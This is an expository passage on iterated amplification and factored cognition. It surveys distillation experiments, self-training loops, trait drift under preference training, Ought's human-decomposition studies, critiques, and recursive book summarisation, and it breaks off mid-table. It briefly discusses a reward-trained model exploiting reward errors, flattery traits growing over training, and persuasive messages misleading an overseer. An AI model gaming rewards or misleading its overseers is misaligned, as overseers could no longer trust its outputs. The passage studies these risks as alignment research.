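Suppose a permutation of eight items sends 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 2, 2 to 7, and 7 back to 1. The question is where item 1 ends up after 13 applications of the permutation.

The program splits 13 into 6 + 6 + 1. It queries one copy of X for where item 1 ends up after six rearrangements, and the copy returns 3. It queries another copy for where item 3 ends up after six, and that copy returns 5. Then it looks up where 5 goes next, which gives the answer, 2.

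X learned to compute sixth powers of a permutation from a team that split 6 into 3 + 3. Applying the permutation three times takes item 1 to 2, and applying it three more times takes 2 to 3. X can compute third powers without help by looking up three facts in a row.

The full tree has 7 questions and 13 lookups for the 13th power, and 31 questions and 63 lookups for the 63rd. The loop splits a question only once and relies on what X learned earlier for the rest, so it never writes out the full tree.

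The training questions are split equally among five groups of powers: the 2nd and 3rd, the 4th to 7th, the 8th to 15th, the 16th to 31st, and the 32nd to 63rd. This choice matters because halving a power always leads to the group below, so every subquestion is also a common training question.

### How X follows the team

Christiano and colleagues plotted accuracy on the permutation task separately for each of these five groups. On the 2nd and 3rd powers, the team's accuracy quickly rises to nearly 100 per cent, since H′ can compute them without X, and X's accuracy then rises too. Once X can compute these powers, the same happens on the 4th to 7th, first for the team and then for X, and the process repeats up to the 63rd power.

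On any group, X is slightly less accurate than the team it imitates. The team is slightly less accurate than X is on the previous group, because it needs several of X's answers to be right. If X answered 98 per cent of sixth powers correctly and its mistakes were independent, the team would answer about 96 per cent of 13th powers correctly. The curves also drop each time the problem size increases, then recover.

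For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of model directly on correct answers. Amplification learned all five tasks with at most a modest slowdown. Producing one answer takes between 3 and 10 calls to X and H′, but X trains on each answer about ten times, so amplification used only about twice as much computation per question as direct training.

The methods differed most in how much outside help they needed. Supervised learning used tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification used between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program. If a person spent a minute on each, 24,000 calls would take 400 hours, and 20 million answers would take 38 years nonstop. Christiano and colleagues expect real tasks to need far more calls, because H′ might have to be a good language model. They also expect that splitting a question will remain much easier to learn than answering it.

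This is good evidence for the distillation claim on these tasks. The small losses at each level did not accumulate into a collapse over five levels, even though X's training target kept changing.

### What the toy problems leave untested

The most important simplification is that a program, rather than a person, splits up the questions. Christiano and colleagues write that their experiments do not show whether people can split up interesting real questions, or whether a model could learn the messy ways people would do it.

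A second simplification is that all five tasks have correct answers available. The researchers used these to measure success, but not to train the loop. On a task without them, such as comparing transport plans, researchers couldn't compare the loop with supervised learning, and they might struggle to tell whether it had worked or had learned to give wrong answers confidently.

X also learned by imitation. For many important applications, the researchers expect to train X on a learned reward instead, much as in recursive reward modelling. The 2018 experiments don't test whether the loop would remain stable if X could raise its score by exploiting errors in the reward.

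The last simplification on their list is that the researchers started with a set of questions that already covered every subquestion. In a realistic project, the designer would start with the questions people care about and have to add the rest. For the transport plans, she may not know which questions about tunnels and timetables will come up until an overseer asks them. The mix of questions also determines how X's limited capacity is divided, so X might not learn to answer a rare subquestion well even if many answers depend on it.

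*Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) points to another limitation. Each run in 2018 trained a new model on one kind of problem, so no model had to learn many types of decomposition at once. The transport question would require a single model to estimate costs, compare waiting times and look for risks.

They also give an example in which distillation should fail. To multiply 384 by 19, a model can split the numbers until it reaches single digits and multiples of ten. But a small network can't learn to multiply large numbers in one step, even from correct answers, and it would generally do worse when it trains on its own. As one remedy, they suggest letting the system choose, for each question, between a quick answer from X and a slower one from the team.

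### First steps towards natural language

In July 2019, Evans and colleagues knew of only one paper that had implemented iterated amplification, and of no published research aimed at questions in natural language. They proposed three projects, none of which they were working on at the time. One would apply the training loop to school mathematics, another would train networks on the step-by-step behaviour of computer programs, and the third would vary the amount of computation from question to question.

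Ought, a non-profit research organisation, tested whether a language model could learn the overseer's role. Its *What we do and why* (2019) describes two projects with OpenAI's language model GPT-2. In one, GPT-2 split questions such as "Which of the schools that Ernest Rutherford attended was founded last?" into subquestions. The system searched Google for each subquestion, combined the results, and answered about 30 per cent of the questions correctly.

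The other project used estimation questions, such as how many cells are in a frog of a certain tiny species. A person would estimate the volume of the frog and divide it by the volume of a cell. GPT-2 could learn to break questions down this way only when the examples followed a strict format, and even then its steps matched the human ones 15 per cent of the time on new questions. Some of the steps that didn't match may also have been reasonable, since there is often more than one way to make an estimate.

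Neither project ran the loop. The first project got its subanswers from Google, and the second only tested question splitting, so no assistant model learned from a team's answers. Ought called the results weak initial evidence that training language models to split questions might be promising. GPT-2 is very weak by today's standards, so the percentages matter less than the contrast with 2018. Imitating people was much harder than imitating the simple program used then, which took only a few thousand examples.

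### Training on answers to harder and harder questions

Some later experiments also retrain the model in a loop, but have no overseer to split questions. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) first train a small transformer on correct answers to easy problems. In each later round, the model answers problems slightly harder than any it has trained on, and then trains on those answers, right or wrong. The loop relies on the model's ability to generalize slightly beyond its training examples, which takes the place of amplification.

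In one experiment, a model began with two million correct sums of numbers with up to 16 digits, written with the units digit first. Each round added 50,000 sums one digit longer, with the model's own answers. The model could eventually add 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, although it had been given correct answers only for numbers of up to 16 digits.

Writing the units first makes addition easier, because each digit of the answer depends only on two digits and a carry. In the usual order, the first digit can depend on all the others, as in 4999 + 5001, where a carry travels from the units to the front. On this harder version, the same loop broke down within ten rounds unless the researchers filtered the model's answers first.

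| Task | Correct answers given up to | Without a filter | With a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, units first | 16 digits | Almost perfect up to 100 digits | Not needed |
| Copying a string of digits | 10 digits | Perfect beyond 120 digits | Not needed |
| Addition, usual order | 10 digits | Collapses within 10 rounds | Over 98% right up to 70 digits |
| Multiplication with written steps | 5 × 5 digits | 13.7% right on 6 × 6 digits | Almost perfect up to 9 × 9 digits |
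| Finding a path through a maze | 9 moves | Collapses | Continues to work up to 30 moves |

Both filters work without access to the correct answers. One discards answers that are much shorter than the longest in the batch, because the models' most common mistake on hard problems was to leave something out. The other trains several models from different random starting points and keeps an answer only if most or all of them give it.

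Agreement between models was strong evidence that an answer was right. When five models multiplied a five-digit number by a six-digit one, they were right 31 per cent of the time on average. When at least four of them agreed, the shared answer was right 93.3 per cent of the time. A long multiplication can go wrong in many ways, so four models seldom make the same mistake. Agreement would be much weaker evidence on yes-or-no questions, which have only one wrong answer. The five models had also trained separately, so they probably shared fewer mistakes than identical copies of X would. Developers could train several versions of X separately too, at several times the cost.

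Lee and colleagues call the collapse an error avalanche. Wrong answers in one round make the model less accurate in the next, which produces more wrong answers. To see how much error causes a collapse, they added artificial mistakes to the training data for units-first addition. The model tolerated them up to a point and then failed. Realistic mistakes, such as a missing digit or a digit off by one, did more harm than random numbers. Models tolerated more mistakes after 20 rounds than after five.

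The models also memorised their old mistakes. When a model got 19-digit sums wrong and then trained on its wrong answers, its accuracy on those sums fell further in later rounds. The 2018 loop may have less of this problem, because it discards each answer after about ten uses and gets new ones from an improved team, whereas here every round's answers stay in the training data.

With each round of training on copying or units-first addition, the models could handle lengths further beyond those they had trained on, so the researchers could increase the length by more each time. In multiplication, larger increases cut the number of rounds needed to reach 10 × 10 digits from 41 to 19. But the researchers used the models' true accuracy to decide how large each increase should be. Developers without correct answers would need another way to tell whether an increase was too large.

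Models trained on multiplication without written steps did so poorly on slightly longer numbers that the loop could not get started, much as Evans and colleagues had feared. Lee and colleagues also describe a 2023 loop by Zhang and Parkes that was closer to amplification. In each round, the model worked out sums step by step and then learned to give the answers without the steps. It progressed from 6-digit to 24-digit addition.

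### Learning from refined answers

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Consistency*, applied a similar loop to competition mathematics. They call it amplify-then-distil and cite Christiano and colleagues as a precedent. Their language models have 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and never receive the correct answers.

In the amplification step, a model solves a problem and then solves it again with its previous solution in view. In testing it does this ten times. The prompt doesn't indicate whether the earlier solution was right, so the model can reuse parts of it or start over. For distillation, the model makes a new attempt, and a frozen copy of the original model, which can see an earlier or more refined solution, predicts each next word of that attempt. The model learns to make the same predictions without seeing that solution.

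The table shows average accuracy on five competitions, before and after 100 training updates.

| Model size | First attempt, before | First attempt, after | Ten refinements, before | Ten refinements, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 34.8% | 42.0% | 39.7% | 50.5% |
| 4 billion | 55.8% | 61.9% | 64.3% | 69.6% |
| 8 billion | 60.1% | 64.2% | 66.3% | 72.2% |

For the smallest model, the first attempt after training was better than the original model's eleventh attempt, so distillation kept all the gains from refinement. The models trained on the test problems without the answers, but the 4-billion-parameter model also improved by two to three percentage points on competitions it hadn't trained on.

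Wu and colleagues also tested whether it helped to update the model that supplied the training solutions. In one version, the solutions always came from the original model. In the other, they came from the current model, so each improvement fed into the next. On the 2026 AIME, an American school competition, accuracy after ten refinements was 74.4 per cent in the first version and 83.3 per cent in the second. On HMMT, another competition, the figures were 47.7 and 51.5 per cent. So the gains built on one another, at least over 100 updates.

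The theory behind the method predicts that this will stop. Suppose each refinement corrects 4 per cent of wrong answers and spoils 2 per cent of right ones. Accuracy then settles at 4/(4 + 2), or about 67 per cent, because at that level as many answers get worse as get better. In general, if each refinement corrects a fraction f of wrong answers and spoils a fraction b of right ones, the limit is f/(f + b). Wu and colleagues prove that, with perfect distillation, the model's first attempt after n updates is as good as the original model's attempt n + 1. Training therefore moves the first attempt towards the limit the original model would reach by refining its answers, but not past it.

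For the 4-billion-parameter model, the measured rates gave a limit of about 65 per cent, averaged over AIME and HMMT. After training and ten refinements, the model scored about 67 per cent. Each competition has only a few dozen problems, so the difference is too small to show that the loop exceeded its limit.

The results also show that training on majority answers can reinforce a model's mistakes. The researchers compared their loop, which trains on refinements, with loops that train on majority answers, including one called TTRL. On six AIME problems, the original 4-billion-parameter model's most common answer was wrong. After TTRL's training, the most common answer was still wrong on all six, and the share of right answers had fallen from 5.7 to 5.0 per cent. Training on refinements raised that share to 12.8 per cent but corrected the most common answer on only two of the six.

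### When a program can check the answers

AlphaZero's training loop uses the rules of the game to determine who won. To test how much a similar check helps, Lee and colleagues added a program to their maze training loop that checked every move and the final destination. The program kept incorrect paths out of the training data, but using only the paths on which three models agreed worked about as well. Checking only the destination was much less effective than checking the moves.

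Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, studied a loop in which every training answer passes an exact check. A language model with 4 billion parameters sees two examples of a change to a piece of text, such as a name or a date, and writes a short program that makes the same change. An interpreter runs the program on further examples, and programs that get these right become training data for the next round. In the title, "amplifies" means that training makes a model better at finding answers it could already find with enough tries, which is different from its meaning in iterated amplification.

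After two rounds, the model was more likely to find a correct program in eight tries but less likely to find one in 64.

| Tasks solved | In 8 tries | In 64 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Easier tasks, before self-training | 46.0% | 68.0% |
| Easier tasks, after two rounds | 53.0% | 61.5% |
| Harder tasks, before self-training | 38.0% | 57.5% |
| Harder tasks, after two rounds | 46.0% | 52.5% |

Self-training made the model concentrate on solutions it could already find and produce rarer ones less often. In all four of Strozzi's training runs, the original model had a higher success rate than the trained model when each was given 64 tries. The gains from training also shrank between the first and second rounds. Averaged across the four runs, the success rate within eight tries rose by 7.2 percentage points and then 1.9 on the easier tasks, and by 5.1 and then 2.8 on the harder ones.

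Two rounds with one small model can't establish a general limit. Strozzi cites ProRL, a study of much longer reinforcement learning in which models learned to solve problems that the original model had failed on every attempt. Strozzi also cites Yue and colleagues, who found the same reversal Strozzi did, in which the original model did better than the trained one when both had many tries.

The contrast with addition suggests that it matters whether the training problems get harder each round, as they did in the addition experiment, while Strozzi's model trained only on tasks of the easier kind. A model that has learned sums of up to 16 digits would almost certainly never produce a correct 100-digit sum, however many times it tried, but the addition loop reached that length without any checker. An exact check prevents an error avalanche, but it can't supply a correct answer that the model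 never produces. Amplification is supposed to supply such answers by splitting questions, so a limit like Strozzi's need not apply to it, though it would if the team could do no better than pick the best of X's own attempts.

### Drift in what nobody checks

X also has to learn the overseer's value judgements, which no program can check. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to a model's attitudes when it trains on its own output. They gave language models one of seven traits, such as flattery, superstitious optimism or contempt for people, and trained each new model on text from the one before. Another language model rated the trait's strength from 1 to 100.

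With supervised learning, the traits mostly faded or stayed the same. When each model trained on enough examples, a trait could last for 20 cycles without getting stronger. A trait grew by 15 points or more in only 12 of the 270 runs with freely written documents, and these cases were sensitive to small changes in the setup. For example, superstitious optimism grew when the first model had learned it from 24 examples, but faded when there were 26. When a trait grew, the text usually became less coherent, and in one case it became little more than strings of lucky emojis.

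Preference training, in which a model learns to favour one response over another, gave a different result. In their main set-up, Roe and colleagues marked the latest model's response as better and the original model's as worse. The traits reliably grew when each cycle continued from the previous model, but mostly did not when each cycle started again from the original model.

The 2018 loop trained X by imitation, which was the safer method in Roe and colleagues' experiments. But it trained the same X continuously, while most of their supervised runs started afresh each cycle. If developers train X on rewards instead, as Christiano and colleagues expect for many important applications, the loop will be more like the runs in which traits grew. The comparison is loose, because an overseer takes part in every round of amplification and none took part in Roe and colleagues' runs. An overseer who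 noticed that X had developed a slight bias towards tunnels could correct for it when combining the answers.

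## Experiments with people who each see only part of a task

The loop experiments provide little evidence about whether people can split up hard questions. Ought studied this part of amplification separately in 2018 and 2019, with groups of people in place of the overseer and the copies of X.

### The factored cognition hypothesis

According to the factored cognition hypothesis, people can do hard thinking by dividing it into small, self-contained pieces, each handled by a worker who sees nothing else. The strongest form of the hypothesis covers any cognitive task, with pieces that take one person about ten minutes. A piece is self-contained if someone who has never seen the larger task can do it. For example, a worker can look up how often the number 5 bus runs under plan A without knowing that a city is choosing between two plans. Ordinary teamwork doesn't test the hypothesis, because colleagues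 usually know what their project is about.

Ought's project page, *Factored Cognition*, describes a thought experiment that sets specific limits on HCH. Each person has 15 minutes to answer a question and can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of herself, who have the same time limit and can delegate in the same way. Ought wanted to know which tasks, if any, could not be done this way.

Researchers can study this without any AI by having a group of people act out a small part of the tree. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* more generally recommends experiments in which people play the models' roles, because the weaknesses of current models then can't affect the result. The drawback is the number of hours people must work. One person with 100 assistants uses about 25 hours, and adding the next level brings the total to about 2,500.

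The theorems about HCH don't settle the question. In a 2018 talk on Ought's project, Ought co-founder Andreas Stuhlmüller argued that if a tree with pointers fails on a problem, it is because people working in short turns can't come up with the right program, not because they can't run it. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, built a system that records and reuses people's steps. After he had worked through two small examples, it could evaluate any expression in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language.

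### Reading questions and a relay

In late 2018, Ought held seven one-hour sessions online, each with 7 to 10 people from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations. In six of them, the participants answered reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. Each participant saw one question at a time, usually for 90 seconds, and could answer it or write subquestions for others. One person needs 5 to 10 minutes to answer such an SAT question. The group needed at least one to two hours, and ran out of time on most of the questions.

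The organisers thought the participants could learn to solve these questions reliably with more time and practice. They also concluded that the 90-second limit made people frantic, and that limiting how much text each person could read and write would be better. Overall, they thought factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

Between September and November 2018, Ben Goldhaber ran a different experiment for Ought, a relay game with no tree of questions. The players were programmers working on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require a short program. One puzzle is to find how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The first player had ten minutes to read the puzzle, write notes in a shared document and start the code. A new player then took over the notes and the code for ten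 minutes, and so on until someone entered the right answer on the website.

In total, 103 programmers volunteered. They started 40 problems and spent 48 hours on them, but solved only four. Goldhaber and his colleagues estimated that one of their players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. At that rate, 48 hours would be enough for 32 to 144 problems.

| Problem | Turns | Longest possible total time | Result |
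|---|---|---|---|
| Prize Strings | 3 | 30 minutes | Solved |
| Empty Chairs | 7 | 1 hour 10 minutes | Unsolved, with good progress |
| A Scoop of Blancmange | 13 | 2 hours 10 minutes | Wrong only in the eighth decimal place |
| Pandigital Step Numbers | 41 | 6 hours 50 minutes | Unsolved, with a bug in one line |

The last problem in the table concerns numbers that contain all ten digits and in which neighbouring digits differ by one, such as 9876543210. The players' program kept a record of which digits a number already contained, but one line marked the first digit as missing, so the program would treat 9876543210 as if it had no 9. The bug was still there when the 41st player finished. Anyone who understood the whole program might have noticed it, but ten minutes was hardly enough to understand a program of that size.

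One player recalled being handed a ten-page document with no clear next step, and in a few cases spending the whole turn reading. The same player made the most progress when someone had already identified a small, separate job. For example, one puzzle needed a fast test for prime numbers, which a player could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest. The hypothesis requires pieces like this, but the players didn't always manage to create them.

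The relay is weak evidence against factored cognition. Nobody measured how long the same players took alone, so the comparison with solo work relies on an estimate. Only 25 problems had a chain of more than five players. Ought noted that some players couldn't have solved these puzzles alone, which makes it hard to attribute a failure to splitting the work. New players also tended to keep working on the puzzle when it would have been more useful to prepare the next person's turn, and they needed several attempts to unlearn this.

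The game didn't require self-contained pieces either. Every player could read the original puzzle and all the notes, and many tried to. The players resembled overseers who pass along the tape of a Turing machine, except that those overseers have a fixed rule for the next step and the players had to invent one. Goldhaber later said the experiment had not been very informative about the larger question, because the choice of puzzles, the teams or the software could each have caused the failures.

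### From producing answers to judging them

In March 2019, Ought switched from factored generation, in which people produce answers piece by piece, to factored evaluation, in which they judge other people's answers piece by piece. If an expert or a trained model can already give good answers, people don't need to rebuild them from small pieces, but they do need a way to tell which are good. Judging is also often easier than answering, and factored generation had turned out to need extremely large trees of subtasks for any interesting task. A model that can't copy people exactly also needs a measure of how good its attempts are, which examples of good answers don't provide.

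Andreas Stuhlmüller compared factored generation to training X by imitation, and factored evaluation to training X on scores.

In the new experiments, a judge was asked a question about a music review, such as what the reviewer thought of the album, and had to choose between two answers. Two experts had read the review, and one of them was trying to mislead the judge. The judge could read at most 650 characters and ask up to six questions. For each question, the two experts gave competing replies, and another judge chose between them in the same way. The experts could lie about anything except what the review said and where it said it.

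By October 2019, more than 60 people were together spending over 150 hours a week on these experiments, but Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably. The trees were still too large. One grew to 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and after more than two months it had not produced an answer. To keep trees small, Ought let the two experts agree on a single branch to explore and concede the others, which is close to what happens in debate.

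The organisers had also hoped that people would develop good strategies as they tried to win, but many of the strategies worked only for music reviews or for the particular rules of the game. Ought decided that its own staff would design strategies and test them on very small trees. One idea already under discussion was to have the experts write out a complete argument at the start, which judges would then check.

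### Judging one step of an argument

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, which Ought published in January 2020, tested a version of this idea on Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90 per cent sure either that the claim was true or that it was false, and in both cases built an argument for it. A second expert chose quotations from the review to undermine each step.

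Each judge saw one step of an argument, but never the review, and gave a probability that the step's conclusion was true. The arguments came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotations for and against it. At depth 2, some judges saw the claim with several subclaims and assumed that the subclaims were true, while others saw one subclaim with quotations. The analysis covered 2,722 judgements of 49 argument trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. At least four people judged each step.

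A weakest-link rule, which accepts a claim only if every step in its tree passes, combined the judgements. Whether a step passes depends on a percentile and a threshold. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 per cent, for example, a step passes if roughly three quarters of its judges give it a probability above 50 per cent.

Ought cared most about precision, the share of accepted claims that are true, because accepting a false claim is more dangerous than rejecting a true one. For each depth, it looked for the settings that kept precision above 80 per cent and gave the highest recall, the share of true claims accepted.

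| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile and threshold | 72nd, 59% | 30th, 69% | 1st, 23% |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Precision | 100% | 82% | 91% |
| Recall | 8% | 36% | 42% |
| Accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |

(The dataset had 51 trees. Two lacked enough judgements for the main analysis but seem to have stayed in the counts for depths 0 and 1.)

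Judges who saw only the claim did hardly better than the 51 per cent accuracy that rejecting every claim would give. When they had to guess whether a claim was true, they were right for 20 of the 51 claims. Seeing evidence helped, but the table doesn't show that depth 2 was better than depth 1. The method classified 34 of 49 claims correctly at depth 2 and 33 of 51 at depth 1, and some judges at depth 2 also saw more text. This is a serious gap in the evidence, because amplification relies on deeper trees doing better than shallow ones.

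Ought chose the settings after seeing the data, and the results at depth 2 change sharply with other settings.

| Percentile and threshold at depth 2 | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st, 29% | 90% | 38% | 67% |
| 25th, 50% | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| 50th, 75% | 60% | 25% | 55% |

A depth-2 tree had about 32 judgements on average, so the 1st percentile was close to the lowest one. With the best settings, a single very sceptical judgement could be enough to reject the claim. This worked better here than a majority vote because judges tended to believe what they read, and on average gave most false claims a probability above 50 per cent. Judges of the same step also disagreed widely.

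A simpler comparison gives better evidence that the method detected some difference between true and false claims. Ought took the 25th percentile of the judgements for each step, then found the lowest of these values in each tree. The lowest value was below 25 per cent in nine trees for false claims and only one for a true claim. If the judges could not tell true claims from false ones, a split at least this favourable would occur less than one time in a hundred, although the 25 per cent threshold was also not fixed in advance.

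Even so, it is unclear how far the result extends beyond these arguments. Ought's own staff wrote the claims and the trees, knew the purpose of the study, and were told to choose claims that suited depth-2 trees.

The weakest-link rule would also work poorly in larger trees. Ought hoped that depth-5 trees would eventually let judges check claims about whole collections of books. If every claim had three subclaims, a depth-5 tree would have 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 steps. Even if each sound step passed 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the rule would accept only about 30 per cent of true claims.

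### Evidence that no short quotation conveys

To study the mistakes, Ought used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 per cent. With these settings, the method accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones. Many of the mistakes came from evidence spread over a whole review.

One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "brats", which could describe teenagers but in this review meant immature adults. Other parts of the review made their age clear, for instance by mentioning that one was a college graduate. The second expert could rebut the claim only with quotations, limited to 200 characters, and no short passage put the words in context. Ought describes the pattern as one in which the claim looks more than 60 per cent likely to be true given only the quotation, but is less than 10 per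 cent likely given the whole review.

True claims had a similar problem. One review praised a film without ever saying that it was good. A long paragraph described a decent woman putting up with one small cruelty after another, including a stranger in a bar who spoiled the plot of the novel she was reading. The whole paragraph gave a favourable impression of the film, but no single sentence said much about its quality. Indirect or ambiguous evidence contributed to six of the 12 wrong rejections, and mistakes by the experts, such as choosing a claim that was not clearly true, contributed to eight.

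In eight of the nine wrong acceptances, judges failed to notice that a key piece of evidence was missing. In one case, the argument was that a reviewer was glad the political message of a film banned in China had spread around the world. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it had spread, but not that he was glad about the politics. He actually wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could only quote the review, so they had no way to point out the gap in the argument.

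Some of these problems look easy to fix. Ought suggested letting the second expert explain an objection in words, and having several people check each claim before anyone builds a tree for it. It also expected larger trees to help with indirect evidence, though it didn't test this. A larger tree could hold more quotations, but someone would still have to form an overall impression from other people's summaries, and each summary might leave out the detail or tone that matters.

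### Why the experiments ended

The film-review study proposed several follow-ups, including a clear test of whether depth 2 is better than depth 1, but it seems no one ran them. Ought had already ended its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019, and then began to build Elicit, at first a tool for forecasters. In October 2020, Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) still listed factored cognition and factored evaluation among approaches "yet unproven".

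Ought's *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session in August 2022, gives the fullest explanation. The staff had found choosing a good task about as hard as choosing a good way to split it up. They could have used essays, exam questions, film reviews or forecasts. When an experiment failed, they couldn't tell whether the method was at fault or whether a simpler task would have tested it better. The findings seemed brittle and unlikely to hold for the systems people would eventually use. Working on a product gave them specific tasks and users who cared about the answers.

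So Ought's reason for stopping wasn't that it had concluded the hypothesis was false. Stuhlmüller later described Elicit as a natural continuation of the earlier work, with language models replacing the human participants. But no one at Ought claimed that the human experiments had succeeded.

### Whether hard problems split up

In 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that the relay's failure had been predictable. He called his piece an uncharitable rant and said his considered opinions were mostly kinder. He described HCH as an infinite bureaucracy, and said anyone who had worked at a company with more than a dozen people would know that people are bad at splitting up intellectual work. He argued that filling the tree with well-meaning people would not solve the problem, because most employees of real bureaucracies already mean well.

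Wentworth also gave the example of a contract, where a business owner knows what she wants from the deal and a lawyer knows the law. People have had centuries, and strong financial reasons, to find a good way of combining their knowledge. Yet he still expected that a business owner who was also an expert in contract law would produce a much better contract than the pair.

An engineer who agreed with him gave a reason why such splits fail. A team of ten can design a better device than any one member could, but only because they constantly explain things to one another and end up understanding much of the same material. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser is to change an algorithm, and a person who sees only the laser won't think of that. The engineer expected the project to collapse if 100 people each spent a tenth as much time on the design.

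Wentworth also argued that a very large tree could mislead the overseer at the top even if everyone in it meant well. Suppose someone far down the tree ignores her question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If her argument is persuasive enough, the overseer above her passes it on, whether or not it is correct. In an exponentially large tree, there would be many such messages, and the most persuasive ones would reach the top. The film-review judges' tendency to believe false claims makes this worry more plausible, though nobody in that study chose which messages to pass on.

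Other researchers thought the comparison with human organisations was misleading, because copies of one model have no departmental politics and developers can develop a good procedure once and use it for every copy. Economists attribute many failures of real organisations to their members' conflicting interests, so one critic asked why copies with the same values and unlimited free labour would still fail. Wentworth answered that he had seen many coordination problems in startups of about 20 people who shared a goal. Even honest people with the same aims often don't know how much work a request will create for someone else.

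Defenders of the idea also played down the relay. One had predicted before anyone played that ten-minute turns would be too short, and said he would have been considerably more optimistic about 30-minute turns. The players were new to the task, and the experiments were tiny compared with what the hypothesis describes. The whole relay took 48 hours of work, slightly less than two people with 100 assistants each would use in Ought's thought experiment. These points weaken the evidence against the hypothesis without supporting the hypothesis itself.

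Amplification also needs only a gain in each round that is larger than the loss in distillation, not the strongest form of the hypothesis. Wentworth himself thought a small team of copies of him would do far better than he could alone. He doubted larger groups because, in his experience, the problems of bureaucracies get worse as they grow.

Training would remove some of the problems caused by size. In round ten the overseer still asks only a few questions, and she doesn't have to read ten pages of notes left by strangers. Splitting the task would also take extra time only during training. But if the team made mistakes because no member saw the whole problem, X would learn them. For example, nobody working on the laser might think to ask about the algorithm. Several mistakes in the film-review study were of this kind, so it is more troubling for amplification than the relay, even though its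 results were better.

The hardest cases may be problems that people can solve only after spending a long time learning new concepts. In the 2018 talk on Ought's project, Stuhlmüller gave the example of an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook. A student who reaches it has solved many easier exercises and built up an intuition for the subject. Workers with 15 minutes each would have to write all of that down in a form others could use, and he wasn't sure how they could do that.

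Stuhlmüller later said the talk's examples involved "a bit of a sleight of hand". They showed people splitting up particular questions, such as how to estimate some quantity. For problems far beyond the overseer's own ability, people would have to split up the process of learning and using concepts, which he thought was harder to get right. Ought's experiments with people didn't use problems that hard. A capable person could have done most of the reading questions, puzzles and reviews alone in less than two hours.

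## Language models that answer by splitting the question

Ought's experiments with people were slow, but a program that uses language models instead of volunteers can work through thousands of subquestions quickly. Most researchers who use models this way measure only whether splitting the question makes the answers more accurate. For amplification to work, splitting must also help a supervisor who couldn't judge the whole answer, and only an experiment that includes such a supervisor can test that.

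### Summaries of summaries

An early experiment at OpenAI did include supervisors. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. Judging a summary properly requires knowing the book, and the people hired for the project took more than 12 hours on average to read one and another hour to summarise it.

A program therefore cut each book into about 200 passages of a few hundred words. The model summarised each passage, then summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. The researchers trained the model on example summaries that people wrote for single steps and on people's choices of the better of two attempts by the model. People only had to read the short text that the model was summarising, so each job took less than a fiftieth of the time needed to read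 and summarise a book.

This work is close to amplification, and Christiano was one of the researchers. But a fixed program split the task, and no one distilled the tree into a model that could summarise a book in one pass.

Two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries got a 6 and just over 15 per cent got a 5. Summaries written by people sometimes got these scores too. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones and scored well below the model's work on any single step.

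This is partly because people rated each summary against the text it was made from, a rule that made supervision quick. Above the lowest level, that text was itself a set of summaries. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, but the passage alone doesn't make this clear, and the model wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". A supervisor one level up could not have noticed the mistake, and might even have marked down a summary that left out the proposal.

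Other information disappeared because it never seemed important enough in any one place. For example, small signs of growing love or resentment may run through a whole book, but each may be too minor to include in a chapter summary. The model also mixed up characters, and one of its summaries of Barack Obama's memoir left out his presidency.

A small side experiment shows how much was lost by writing the lower-level summaries without knowing what the information was for. The ordinary summaries gave correct answers to 10 of 100 questions about books and film scripts. Rerunning the whole tree for each question, with the question attached to every step, gave 29 correct answers. An overseer in amplification already has this advantage, because she writes her subquestions with the main question in mind. Tailoring the tree to the question does mean building a new one each time.

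Training the upper levels went badly. The last large model that Wu and colleagues trained on the full tree was worse than the one before it, and they couldn't work out why. One possible cause is that supervision got worse higher up, since people agreed less with one another when the summaries they worked from were incoherent. Wu and colleagues wanted to let supervisors look up the original text, but the models of the time could process only about 1,500 words at once.

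### Written steps and actual reasoning

Reading a model's reasoning helps a supervisor only if the model used that reasoning to reach its answer, in which case researchers call the reasoning faithful. To test whether splitting questions makes reasoning more faithful, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic compared three ways of answering 1,200 multiple-choice questions with an early version of Claude (*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, 2023).

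In ordinary chain of thought, the model reasons step by step in one text. In the second method, it writes subquestions and answers them, still in one text. In the third, factored decomposition, each subquestion goes to a fresh copy of the model that is given only that subquestion. If the question is whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, one copy gives the year The Shins formed (1996), another gives the year Paramore formed (2004), and a final call compares them.

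| | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one text | Subquestions in fresh contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
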